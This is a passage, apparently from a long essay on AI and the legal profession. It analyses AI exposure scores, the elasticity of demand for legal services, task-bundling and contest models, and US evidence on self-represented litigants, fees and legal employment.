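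The critics are right that the rules stop some useful help, but a low number of complaints doesn't prove that unlicensed advice is safe, because a person who loses her home after bad advice may never learn that the advice was the cause. Some of the harm is well documented, particularly in immigration, where people have missed deadlines or been deported after relying on unlicensed consultants.

The current licensing rules already let one lawyer sign any number of briefs, provided he makes a reasonable inquiry into each. In the earlier example, a lawyer who used AI could finish only about 2.2 briefs in the ten hours that one used to take, because he had to check them. If he signed ten in that time, he would have an hour for each. For a brief that cited 16 cases, that is less than four minutes per case, even if he did nothing else. Few judges would call that reasonable with today's tools. But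 the standard depends on the circumstances, and Formal Opinion 512 ties the amount of checking to the tool, so a lawyer with very reliable software may be able to justify checking less. Young's plan to check only a sample of Garfield's documents is an early example.

Accountability protects more of lawyers' hours when they have to take part in the work personally. In Remus and Levy's billing data, court work, advice, negotiation and other communication made up about 35% of hours at the largest firms and 28% at smaller ones. If a lawyer must also do all analysis and strategy personally, the totals rise to about 64% and 55%. A lawyer has to answer for the rest of the work, from drafting to document review, but doesn't have to do it personally.

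## From faster tasks to fewer lawyers: what the economics says

A lawyer who gives the drafting to AI finishes each matter in fewer hours. The firm may then need fewer lawyers, or it may cut its prices and win enough new business to keep them all. The objection's sixth premise depends on the firm winning that new business.

### How exposure scores are built

News stories about jobs at risk often rely on an exposure score, such as Goldman's 44% for legal work. Economists calculate these scores in several ways.

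In 2023 Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored occupations by how closely the abilities they require relate to what AI does. The US government's O*NET database lists how much each occupation relies on 52 abilities, from written comprehension to stamina, and survey respondents judged how closely each ability relates to AI. An occupation's score is the average of those judgements, weighted by how much it relies on each ability. A job that needed only written comprehension (relatedness 0.9, weight 20) and stamina (0.1, weight 5) would score (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5) / 25, or 0.74. Lawyers score high because their work relies heavily on reading and writing, regardless of how well AI does legal reading and writing.

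Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), scored tasks instead. They had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. In their middle estimate, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and three score 1 and four score 0.5, its exposure is 50%. But a task counts as exposed whether AI would halve the time it takes or eliminate it. If the ten tasks take equally long, using AI for the seven exposed ones could save from 35% to 70% of the hours.

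Both scores estimate what AI could do. In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, published a measure called observed exposure, which also considers what people use Claude for at work. Tasks count for more when Claude does them outright than when it helps a person do them. But the measure covers only one company's product, and a conversation about a contract may come from a shop owner who would never have hired a lawyer.

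None of these scores is a forecast of job losses. The two from 2023 don't account for whether firms adopt AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most US firms were using it lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs so far looked small and mixed. None of the three scores accounts for how clients respond when legal work gets cheaper. Eloundou's score and observed exposure also treat a job as a list of separate tasks.

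### Hours, prices and demand

Suppose drafting and research take 40% of the hours in a typical matter, and AI cuts those hours by 75%. Each matter then takes 30% fewer hours. If competition forces firms to lower their prices by 30% too, clients will bring more matters. How many more depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With a constant elasticity, a price that falls to 0.7 of its old level multiplies the number of matters by 0.7 to the power −*e*. Total hours, and so the number of lawyers if each works as much as before, change by the factor

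0.7 × 0.7^(−*e*) = 0.7^(1−*e*).

At an elasticity of 1, the extra matters exactly replace the lost hours. The number of lawyers falls if elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The result also depends on how much of the saving reaches clients.

| Elasticity *e* | Lawyers if prices fall 30% | If prices fall 15% | If prices don't fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −24% | −30% |
| 1 | no change | −18% | −30% |
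| 1.5 | +20% | −11% | −30% |

If firms pass on only half of the saving, the elasticity must be about 2.2 for employment to hold steady. The sixth premise therefore holds only if prices fall and buyers respond strongly.

The starting figures are on the high side. Drafting and research took somewhere between 17% and 49% of hours in the corporate billing data, so 40% is towards the top of the range. Cutting that time by 75% also leaves little time for checking. In the earlier example of a $4,000 brief, AI saved 55% of the lawyer's time after counting the time he spent checking citations. If we use 55% instead of 75%, hours per matter fall by 22%, and an elasticity of 0.5 means 12% fewer lawyers.

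Prices may also fall less than billable hours do. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of small firms in which lawyers spent 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work. They spent the rest finding clients, doing administrative work and collecting payment. Cutting the billable hours by 30% would shorten such a lawyer's day by about 40 minutes, or 9%, so her costs would barely change. AI could lower her prices much more by taking over the administrative work.

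Economists have no agreed estimate of the elasticity *e* for legal services, and a single figure would hide large differences between clients. A company defending a $50 million claim buys the defence it needs at almost any price. A tenant who can't afford $3,000 might hire a lawyer at $1,000. Elasticity could therefore be below 1 at the top of the market and above 1 at the bottom.

For clients at the bottom, though, a cheaper lawyer now competes with a nearly free chatbot. Zhang and colleagues' study of how clients divide legal work models a person who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop the claim, and who picks whichever is worth most to her after costs. Suppose a lawyer charges $6,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person representing herself wins 30% of the time and spends $5,000 worth of effort writing the papers. AI cuts that effort to $1,000.

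| Value of the claim | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under $3,300 | Drops it | Drops it |
| $3,300 to $10,000 | Drops it | Represents herself |
| $10,000 to $16,700 | Hires a lawyer | Represents herself |
| Over $16,700 | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer |

Now the lawyer uses AI too and cuts his price by 30%, to $4,200. Without chatbots, the lower price would have brought him new clients with claims of $7,000 to $10,000. With chatbots, people hire him only for claims above about $10,700. He wins back most of the clients he had lost but gains none of those new ones, and each matter takes fewer hours. More people pursue claims, in line with the sixth premise, but the additional people don't go to lawyers.

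These numbers are invented, and the model holds the chances of winning fixed. If AI also raised a self-represented person's chance to 40%, the lawyer would keep only clients with claims above $16,000. If people who use chatbots win less often than they expect, they may go back to hiring a lawyer.

### When one weak step spoils the result

The calculation so far treats drafting as separate from the rest of a matter. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which the steps of a job depend on one another. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. According to *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, the model's central idea is that the whole process fails if any step fails.

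Suppose Novak's lawyer has to find the facts, choose the claims, draft the brief and argue at the hearing, gets each step right 90% of the time, and loses the case with a single mistake. All four steps go right 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. AI that raises drafting to 99% lifts this only to 72%, because the other three steps still fail as often as before.

But the lawyer also has more time for the other three steps. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds this effect to Kremer's model. In its version, a worker has a fixed amount of time and spreads it over the remaining tasks when a machine takes one over. If the extra time raises each of the other three steps from 90% to 95%, the chance that everything goes right becomes 85%. The firm might even gain from AI that drafts worse than the lawyer. With drafting at 85% and the other steps at 95%, the chance is 73%, compared with 66% when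 the lawyer does all four steps himself.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. These scores add up tasks as if automating one had no effect on the value of the others. In their model, a lawyer's remaining tasks become more valuable as AI takes over others, so the lawyer's income can rise. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when AI improves smoothly. A firm might gain little from software that drafts if a lawyer must still read the whole file to check the draft, but a lot from software that can also check it reliably. Several years without job losses are therefore weak evidence that none will follow.

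Each lawyer's income could also rise while the number of lawyers falls. In the example, Novak's lawyer spends the saved hours on her case, but he could instead take on another client and keep the quality of his work on each case the same. If every lawyer did that and clients didn't bring enough extra cases, firms would need fewer lawyers. The protection also lasts only while some important step still needs a person, as in Amodei's history of farming.

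### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Whether firms can hand some tasks to AI and leave the rest with fewer people depends on how tightly the tasks are tied together. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can help one person do both, or it can do one task while a person does the other.

In a weak bundle, a firm can separate the tasks cheaply. AI does one of them, the job shrinks to what remains, and workers lose their jobs if demand for the product is inelastic enough. Document review in a large lawsuit is a good example, because a firm can give it to almost anyone with instructions. In a strong bundle, a firm can't move one task elsewhere without damaging the other, so AI makes the worker better at the whole job but doesn't replace her.

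Novak's case looks like a strong bundle in one respect. Her lawyer learned about the voicemail because he read the employer's motion himself, knew her and could phone her. If he had sent the drafting elsewhere, nobody might have asked her. But a firm could also connect these tasks by giving an AI agent the interview notes and the motion and allowing it to question the client itself. The harder it is to pass information between the people or systems that do the tasks, the stronger the bundle, and AI may make that easier.

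According to notes Princeton published on an economics webinar, the real threat to workers in Garicano's theory is unbundling rather than automation. If coordination costs fall far enough, AI does most of the tasks and leaves people with "only shells of jobs". More people can do such a job, so its pay collapses. Licensing would slow this in law, since only a lawyer can do what is left of a lawyer's job. Without licensing, lawyers could lose most of their income even if their number held steady, and a forecast of that number would miss the loss.

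According to the notes, there is a lack of good research on which bundles will survive, but the survivors will probably combine high cognitive and social skills. That would favour a lawyer who interviews, negotiates and appears in court over one who researches all day.

### When clients take the work back

Companies that buy legal services can also do more of the work themselves. In *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization*, a paper for the Brookings Institution in autumn 2026, Garicano argues that AI may reduce specialists' cost advantage and move work from them to their clients.

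Specialist law firms exist because learning an area of law takes a lot of work, but a lawyer who has learned it can use it for many clients. A manufacturer that faces one export-control question a year would waste money by employing an expert on export controls. If AI supplies that knowledge on request, the manufacturer's general lawyer may not need to send the question out. Garicano describes a similar effect of earlier technology on his research page, *ai research and policy*. In a 2014 study with three colleagues, he found that tools that made information easier to get, such as databases, let junior workers solve more problems themselves, whereas tools that made communication easier, such as email, led them to send more problems to a central expert. AI seems to do both, so this evidence doesn't settle whether general lawyers will keep more legal work or send more of it to specialists.

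Zhang and colleagues put the client's choice into a formula. Let *F* be the yearly cost of keeping the expertise in-house, *c* the further cost of each piece of work done there, and *p* the price an outside firm charges. The client saves money by doing the work itself if it needs more than

*q* = *F* / (*p* − *c*)

pieces a year. Suppose a company would pay $300,000 a year for in-house contract expertise plus $3,000 per contract, and an outside firm charges $6,000. The company should do the work itself if it has more than 100 contracts. If AI lowers the fixed cost to $200,000 and the cost per contract to $1,500, the threshold drops to about 44. But outside firms have AI too. If they cut their price to $3,500, the threshold goes back to 100 and nothing moves.

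When work does move in-house, some lawyers' jobs move with it, so the total number of lawyers needn't fall. The number would fall if companies' existing lawyers could use AI to absorb the extra work, which Zhang and colleagues consider possible. At a 2026 conference for legal departments, attendees and speakers told Law360 that they would use AI to do some work internally but keep outside lawyers for complex matters and large projects (*AI Won't Totally Replace Outside Counsel, In-House Leaders Say*, 2026). They buy outside lawyers' services, so they have less reason than law firms to exaggerate the need for those services.

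The same study explains why prices at expensive firms might not fall. Suppose a firm would charge $200 an hour above its costs if all its clients shopped around, and $500 if none of them cared much about price. With an even mix of work, the study's formula gives a markup of about $286. If cheaper competitors with AI then win enough of the price-sensitive work that it makes up only a quarter of what remains, the firm sells fewer hours, but its most profitable markup rises to about $364. For the clients who remain, the calculation in which prices fall along with hours doesn't apply, and neither does the sixth premise.

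### Opponents who also have AI

Curl and colleagues argue that cheaper legal work won't, by default, reduce what clients pay for the results they want. Licensing rules are one reason. They also point out that the outcome of a lawsuit often depends less on how good a party's lawyers are than on whether they are better than the other side's. If AI lets both sides do twice as much work, each may have to do twice as much to keep the same chance of winning.

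A textbook model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock makes this precise. Two sides dispute $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done. If a unit of work costs *c*, each side does best to buy 100,000 / (4*c*) units, which costs $25,000 whatever *c* is. If AI halves *c*, each side buys twice as much work, spends the same amount and still has an even chance of winning. The elasticity here equals 1. Lawyers lose no hours to AI, as long as the $25,000 still pays for lawyers and not for software.

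A party can't easily opt out, because if only its opponent halves its costs, the opponent's chance of winning rises from 50% to 67%. But the model leaves out the merits of the case. Where the law and the facts clearly favour one side, extra work changes little, so the two sides are likely to stop adding it sooner.

Curl and colleagues rely mainly on the history of discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Electronic search could have made discovery cheaper. But the side requesting documents doesn't pay for the search, so it gains by asking for too much, and the side responding can bury the useful pages in useless ones. Lawyers used such tricks with paper documents too, and one firm printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to deter opponents from reading them. Digital files gave both sides far more to request and send. A trade group of defence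 lawyers estimated that parties produced more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

Among the 200 largest US companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, an increase of about 40% after inflation. These figures don't show that digital documents caused the increase, or what the companies would have spent without search software. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on discovery is thin. Still, better software for reading documents didn't make large lawsuits cheap.

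Contracts have also grown longer, with the typical agreement to buy a company going from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The legal scholar John Coates thinks the added pages deal with real risks, so some of this growth may be worth paying for. Negotiating a contract is also less of a contest than a lawsuit, because good lawyers can find terms that leave both sides better off.

Extra legal work helps lawyers keep their jobs only if people do it. If a matter takes 100 hours, 40 of them for drafting and research, and AI cuts those 40 to 10, the matter now takes 70. To fill the missing 30 hours with more drafting and research, the lawyers would have to produce four times as much of it. That is unlikely for a single motion, because most courts limit the length of briefs, but easier to imagine in discovery or if each side files many more motions. Checking and answering the other side's filings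 would also add hours, unless AI does most of that too.

The argument about opponents is also hard to reconcile with the sixth premise. If results stay as expensive as before, there won't be a surge of new clients. Lawyers could keep their jobs because law gets cheaper and more people buy it, or because law doesn't get cheaper and each dispute takes more work, but both reasons can't apply to the same dispute.

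### Judges and clients still have to read

Even if AI did all the lawyers' work for nothing, someone would still have to decide the case. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor whom Curl and colleagues cite, estimates very roughly that AI will increase the volume of litigation two to five times. Judges could then take longer, give more of the work to assistants, or make it harder to sue. When technology made it cheap to file debt collection suits by the thousand, some courts responded by handing cases to assistants or accepting weak evidence.

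Delay reduces the value of a lawsuit. If Novak has to wait four years for a ruling, she will accept a smaller settlement now, and someone with a weaker claim may not sue at all. Judges' limited time therefore holds down demand for lawyers in the long run, although the first wave of filings would raise it.

A company that signs a contract has the same problem on a smaller scale. AI might draft fifty good clauses in a second, but somebody at the company needs time to understand what those clauses commit the company to. Curl and colleagues expect in-house lawyers to spend more of their time on this and on business strategy. People can also skip the reading, as most do with privacy policies. Curl and colleagues attribute this to weak bargaining power and low stakes. They admit that their wish to keep people involved is a value judgement rather than a finding.

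### Exceptions and replies

Some legal work, such as writing a will, has no opponent. A better will for one person doesn't make her neighbour's worse. Curl and colleagues accept that the argument about opponents doesn't apply to estate planning, so AI should make it cheaper. The elasticity formula then applies to lawyers who mainly write simple wills. They keep their jobs only if enough people without wills buy one from a lawyer instead of making one with a chatbot.

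The race also depends on both sides having lawyers. Most people sued over a debt don't respond, and the company suing them already files its cases cheaply. AI would narrow that gap even if the company used it too, because giving someone a simple defence when they had none changes more than slightly improving the company's standard papers. So AI could improve results for people without lawyers while leaving the cost of disputes between large companies unchanged.

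Clients can also refuse to pay for the race. Hourly billing rewards a firm for doing more work, and a fixed price or budget removes that reward. In Tullock's model, if one side caps its spending at $12,500 instead of $25,000, its opponent's best reply is to spend about $22,900, and the capped side's chance of winning falls from 50% to 35%. The capped side gives up about $14,600 in expected winnings but saves $12,500, so the cap costs it only about $2,100. The two sides' combined legal spending falls by 29%. A client can set a cap without its opponent's agreement, so the race protects lawyers' jobs less than it first appears to.

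Courts could slow the race directly. Federal judges can already appoint one neutral expert, paid by both parties, in place of two rival ones, and can put an outsider called a special master in charge of discovery. More judges would relieve the shortage of decisions, but Arbel calculates that moving all US civil legal aid money, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would raise their capacity by at most 30%, while the extra cases would probably require doubling it.

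The most radical reply is to let AI decide. In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker instead of a court, and some legal scholars argue that they should be free to choose an AI system. Curl and colleagues, who oppose replacing judges with AI, see advantages in this if both sides really agree to it. A consumer facing a debt claim might prefer a quick ruling to years of waiting, and researchers could compare the results with those of human arbitrators. Opponents argue that US arbitration law implies a human arbitrator, since it uses the words "he or they", and that companies often impose arbitration on customers in contracts they can't negotiate. If AI arbitration did spread, human decision-makers' time would no longer be a limit, and people with small disputes would have little reason to pay a lawyer to argue before a system that rules the same day.

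## What has happened to legal jobs, prices and self-representation

To choose between these models, it would help to know whether legal services are getting cheaper and whether people have begun to do without lawyers. The fullest US evidence on both comes from a November 2026 study by Zhang and two colleagues. All three work for micro1, whose legal AI benchmarks appear in the study, and one, Isabel Yang, led the work on those benchmarks. They disclose this and say that their findings on courts, spending, jobs and revenue don't depend on micro1's data.

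### More people in court without a lawyer

The court figures come from yearly totals for 89 of the 94 federal districts. They exclude four territories and a Florida district where a mass lawsuit over earplugs brought in several hundred thousand short complaints.

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Non-prisoner civil cases with a self-represented party |
|---|---|
| 2005 to 2022 | 10.7% on average, never outside 9.5% to 12.1% |
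| 2022 | 11.6% |
| 2023 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 16.8% |

Courts might have changed a fee or a way of recording cases, which could raise the share even without AI. So Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions from prisoners in the same districts. About nine in ten of those petitions come from people without lawyers, and prisoners generally can't use chatbots. A change in how a court works should affect both groups, so a difference between them would suggest a cause that reaches only people outside prison.

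The estimate for each district is the change in the non-prisoner share since 2022 minus the change in the prisoner share. The overall difference was 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The 2025 figure is larger than the 5.2-point rise in the non-prisoner share alone, partly because the prisoner share fell. The prisoner share had been falling by about 0.2 points a year for a decade, so part of the 6.6 points reflects that older trend. Without the trend, the rise by 2025 was 5.7 points.

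Nothing similar had happened in the years before ChatGPT. When Zhang and colleagues looked for breaks at other dates between 2008 and 2020, the largest three-year increase was 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 for 2023 to 2025.

### Whether AI caused the rise

The comparison with prisoners accounts only for influences that affect both groups. If something other than AI led people outside prison to sue without lawyers, the result would look the same. The share of prisoners suing without lawyers also starts so close to 100% that it has little room to rise, so it is an imperfect guide to what would have happened to everyone else without AI.

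Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two other causes. It responds to an earlier study of the same surge, Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), but its argument applies equally here. One proposed cause is hardship. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The other is reduced federal enforcement. By October 2025 the government's consumer finance agency had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new lawsuits. People whose complaints an agency might once have pursued may have gone to court themselves.

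Hardship looks like the weaker explanation. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) counted only plaintiffs, who start lawsuits, and found about the same increase, even though people who can't pay their debts are usually defendants. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fee waived because of low income also fell, from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% after it. Georgetown Law adds that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, but in Zhang and colleagues' figures it never exceeded 12.1% in those years.

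Reduced enforcement is harder to dismiss as an explanation, because its timing partly fits. The largest jump relative to prisoner petitions came in fiscal 2025, and the new administration took office about a third of the way through that year. But ChatGPT's weekly users also roughly tripled between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, so timing alone can't separate the two explanations. The share itself, however, rose more in fiscal 2024, before the change of government, than in fiscal 2025.

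Zhang and colleagues found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose most in cases where a person has to write a complaint from scratch. In civil rights cases, it rose from an average of 26% to 38%. It barely moved in intellectual property cases, and it fell in Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Filings in California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form and lawyers generally can't appear, didn't rise. A tool that mainly makes writing easier would produce roughly this pattern, which is the best evidence that AI played a part. Weaker civil rights enforcement could also explain some of the rise, so although AI probably contributed, nobody knows how much.

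### Whether lawyers lost these clients

The number of people in court without lawyers can rise without lawyers losing clients. Shah and Levy distinguish entrants, who would otherwise not have sued, from switchers, who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases in the districts Zhang and colleagues studied rose by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases with lawyers rose by 21%, from 169,308 to 205,232. If most of the additional self-represented litigants were switchers, the number of cases with lawyers should have fallen or at least stopped growing.

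The starting year matters, though. Cases with lawyers were down 3% from fiscal 2019. Cohen-Sasson, who compared average filings before and after ChatGPT's release, also found a 3% fall, but no clear sign that AI had displaced lawyers. In civil rights, filings with and without lawyers both rose. In the other category with a large surge, a mixed group of claims under federal statutes, filings by lawyers had been falling since before ChatGPT's release.

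By a rough calculation, lawyers lost at most about 6% of their federal civil cases to the rise in self-representation. If the self-represented share had stayed at 11.6%, about 12,800 more of the cases filed in fiscal 2025 would have had lawyers on both sides. The 6% figure assumes that all the self-represented people in those cases would have hired lawyers. The true figure is probably lower, since some of them would never have sued.

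State and local courts, however, handle more than 90% of US civil cases, and Shah and Levy expect a larger effect there than in federal courts because the rules are simpler. Much legal help also never reaches a court. If Novak had asked a chatbot whether her dismissal was legal, believed it when it said yes and looked for another job, no court or employment record would show that a lawyer had lost a client.

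### How AI-written cases fare

Shah and Levy ran 1,600 federal complaints through software that detects AI-generated text. The share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors often make mistakes, and that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite didn't cover legal writing. But the software wrongly flagged only one of the 800 complaints that dated from before ChatGPT. It could still miss AI text that a person has reworded, in which case 18% is too low.

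Cohen-Sasson examined what happened to such cases. No record shows who used AI, so the study scored about 12,800 self-represented complaints, all in the two categories with the largest surges, on three signs of AI writing: sentences of even length, words unusually common in AI text, and a varied vocabulary. The flagged complaints did no better in court than the unflagged ones, though they looked more professional. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the flagged ones had 37% more legal citations per thousand words.

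| Complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, without a standard form | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won, of those that reached a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins could easily be chance, because only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is more reliable, but *The New Pro Se* can't show that AI made anyone's case worse. One explanation the study offers is that AI adds citations and formal language without adding legal merit. AI may also bring weaker cases to court. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others. First-time plaintiffs may know less about what a court requires.

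The study's case selection could also create some of the gap, because it includes only cases that have ended. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they tend to be more recent than other complaints, and a recent case that is already over must have ended quickly, often by dismissal.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by counting only what happens within 180 days of filing, for cases at least that old. They found little change in outcomes for self-represented cases as a whole. Of the cases that ended in that time, judges dismissed about 60% before capable AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Because the number of cases also grew, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900.

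Mistakes can cost these litigants money. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, judges in more than a dozen lawsuits against employers such as Dell and Fox News warned or penalised self-represented workers whose AI-written briefs contained fake or misstated precedents. An observer quoted in the article had also seen better pleadings.

These cases create work for lawyers on the other side. A docket is the court's list of motions, replies, orders and other events in a case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days, up from 16.9 before capable AI. The average for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. This is what we would expect from the argument about opponents who both have AI, although docket entries don't measure hours of work and the figures don't show who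 or what wrote the filings.

### Spending and fees

Households haven't cut back on lawyers. Zhang and colleagues found that household spending on legal services, adjusted for prices, was 12% above its 2010 to 2019 trend in 2025. That trend was slightly downward, so 2025 spending was about 10% above the trend value for 2019. AI can't explain most of the increase, because spending was already 9% above trend in 2022. But the increase is evidence against large numbers of people having replaced their lawyers with chatbots, which should have reduced spending.

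Fees at the most expensive firms have gone up. In 2025 revenue at the 100 highest-earning US law firms grew by 13%. At the 50 of those firms that Thomson Reuters has data on, billable hours grew by 0.1% and hourly rates by about 9%. Hours and rates don't fully account for the revenue growth, because the revenue figure includes fixed fees and foreign offices and covers more firms.

Average rates can rise even when the price of the same work stays the same. Suppose a firm sells 100 hours at $1,200 and 100 at $800, for an average of $1,000. If its clients take 20 of the cheaper hours elsewhere and buy 20 more of the expensive ones, the average rises by 4%, although neither price has changed. Something like this may be happening. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and about $600 at others, and Thomson Reuters reports that companies are sending more of their routine work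 to the cheaper firms. Midsize firms' hours grew by about 5% in the second half of 2025.

Companies were moving work this way long before generative AI, so Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the shift to AI. They found that firms with lower revenue per lawyer use AI more, judging by a survey of the firms' junior lawyers. The ten firms in the top tier for AI use earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom tier. Cheaper firms may have more to gain from AI because they compete on price, but the correlation is modest and covers only 41 firms.

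Hours also did not fall fastest in the kinds of work that AI does best. They fell in patent and tax work, where AI scores relatively well on Harvey's benchmark, but mostly before 2022.

The objection's sixth premise depends on legal work getting cheaper, which hasn't happened at the top of the market. Large firms have kept their revenue and hours without any price cut that could have brought in new clients. If AI has lowered their costs, they have so far kept the savings or spent them on doing more work for each client.

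### Lawyers inside client companies

AI could also lead companies to hire their own lawyers and send less work to firms. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of this through 2024. The share of lawyers employed in the private sector, excluding partners, who worked outside the legal industry rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT. Industries that adopted AI faster didn't hire more lawyers either, though the survey behind this comparison covers any business use of AI, even if a factory uses it only to inspect bottles.

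Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI can't yet complete complex assignments reliably, so companies aren't bringing work in-house. Their employer has an interest in that conclusion, but Harvey's benchmark supports it too. Companies' existing lawyers may also be absorbing extra work, which wouldn't show up in a count of lawyers.

### Jobs for lawyers, paralegals and support staff

Employment in the US legal industry grew by 2,400 jobs in October 2026 to a record high, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*. In July it stood at 1.245 million, 21,700 (1.8%) more than a year earlier (Mehta, *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*). These totals combine lawyers, paralegals, secretaries and everyone else who works at a law firm, so they wouldn't change if a firm replaced ten secretaries with ten lawyers. They also leave out lawyers who work for companies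 or the government.

In its latest projections, from August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in legal occupations as a group to grow about as fast as average between 2025 and 2035, with 82,600 openings a year. Average growth for all jobs is 3.5%, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). The previous projections, for 2024 to 2034, show how much the outlook differs among legal occupations.

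| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 864,800 | +35,900 (4%) |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | +600 (0%) |
| Legal secretaries and administrative assistants | 156,300 | −9,000 (−6%) |

O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* reports the decline for secretaries from the same projections. Firms could shrink this group without layoffs by leaving some posts empty, since the bureau still expects 19,600 openings a year as people retire or change jobs.

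Paralegals are a useful group to watch because they do much of the work that AI does well, such as organising files, research and drafting, and courts don't require a paralegal's signature. There is no sign so far that their numbers have fallen. WageDex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, which republishes official data, lists 392,880 jobs in May 2025. That is more than the 2024 figure in the table, though the two counts use different methods. Paralegals' median pay rose 3% in the year to May 2025, to $62,890, while lawyers' rose nearly 6%, to $159,670.

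The bureau's projections are a weak test of forecasts about AI. The bureau allows for new technology, but its published case studies on how it accounts for AI rely on information from June 2024. In Harvey's first results, from May 2026, the best agent completed 7% of assignments, so even the latest job counts mostly describe a market in which AI could seldom finish a junior lawyer's work without help.

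A fall in hiring would also be slow to show up in total employment. The 2024 projections include about 31,500 openings for lawyers a year. If AI led employers to leave a fifth of those unfilled, there would be 6,300 fewer lawyers after a year, or 0.7% of the profession. The legal industry's growth over the past year was more than three times as large and could easily have hidden such a loss.

Graduate hiring should give an earlier warning. Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires* reports that the Class of 2025 had near-record employment, and that large firms hired more of its graduates than any other kind of employer. Federal government hiring fell sharply. Mehta adds that the number of graduates taking jobs at firms with more than 500 lawyers declined, which fits the forecasts better.

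One year's decline could have many causes. Large US firms also usually choose recruits about two years before the job starts, so most offers to this class date from 2023 or 2024. If those firms have cut recruitment because of the AI available in 2026, the effect will mostly appear in the classes of 2027 and 2028.

### Firms that cut staff or do without juniors

In November 2025 Clifford Chance, one of London's largest law firms, proposed cutting about 50 business-services jobs in the city, roughly a tenth of that staff, and named AI as one of the reasons. The jobs were in departments such as finance and human resources, and the firm was also doing more of this work in cheaper offices abroad. The people at risk weren't lawyers, although the case is often cited as evidence that AI is replacing lawyers. An employer may also prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

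Some US law firms operate without associates, the salaried lawyers below partner. Law360 Pulse's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* describes Pierson Ferdinand, which Michael Pierson and Joel Ferdinand founded as their idea of the elite firm of the future. It opened in January 2024 with more than 100 partners, many of them from FisherBroyles, which had done without associates for years. Experienced lawyers could evidently run a firm this way before AI could do much of an associate's work. AI may now let them take on bigger cases, or let more firms copy them.

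A firm without juniors still employs lawyers. If it takes a case that a traditional firm would have staffed with one partner and three associates, its software and its own partner do the associates' work. The new firm lays off no associates because it never employed any. The job loss would appear, if at all, as slower hiring at the traditional firm, where nobody would attribute it to AI.

### Where experienced lawyers would come from

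A firm without associates also relies on lawyers whom other firms trained. In *From up or out to up and out*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins describe the usual large firm as a pyramid in which many juniors do high-volume work, such as reviewing contracts, and the money they bring in supports a smaller number of partners. The juniors either advance or leave. Roberts and Wilkins argue that if AI does the juniors' work, the profession risks losing the expertise it most needs to use AI well.

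Firms might stop training new lawyers even if they all want experienced ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new associate costs her firm $350,000 a year and brings in $500,000, so the firm makes $150,000 a year while she learns. If AI does half of her work and clients stop paying for that half, she brings in $250,000 and the firm loses $100,000 a year. It might accept that loss to have a good partner in ten years. But after four years, when the firm has lost $400,000 on her, a rival could hire her by offering slightly more pay. Each firm would therefore do better to let the others do the training.

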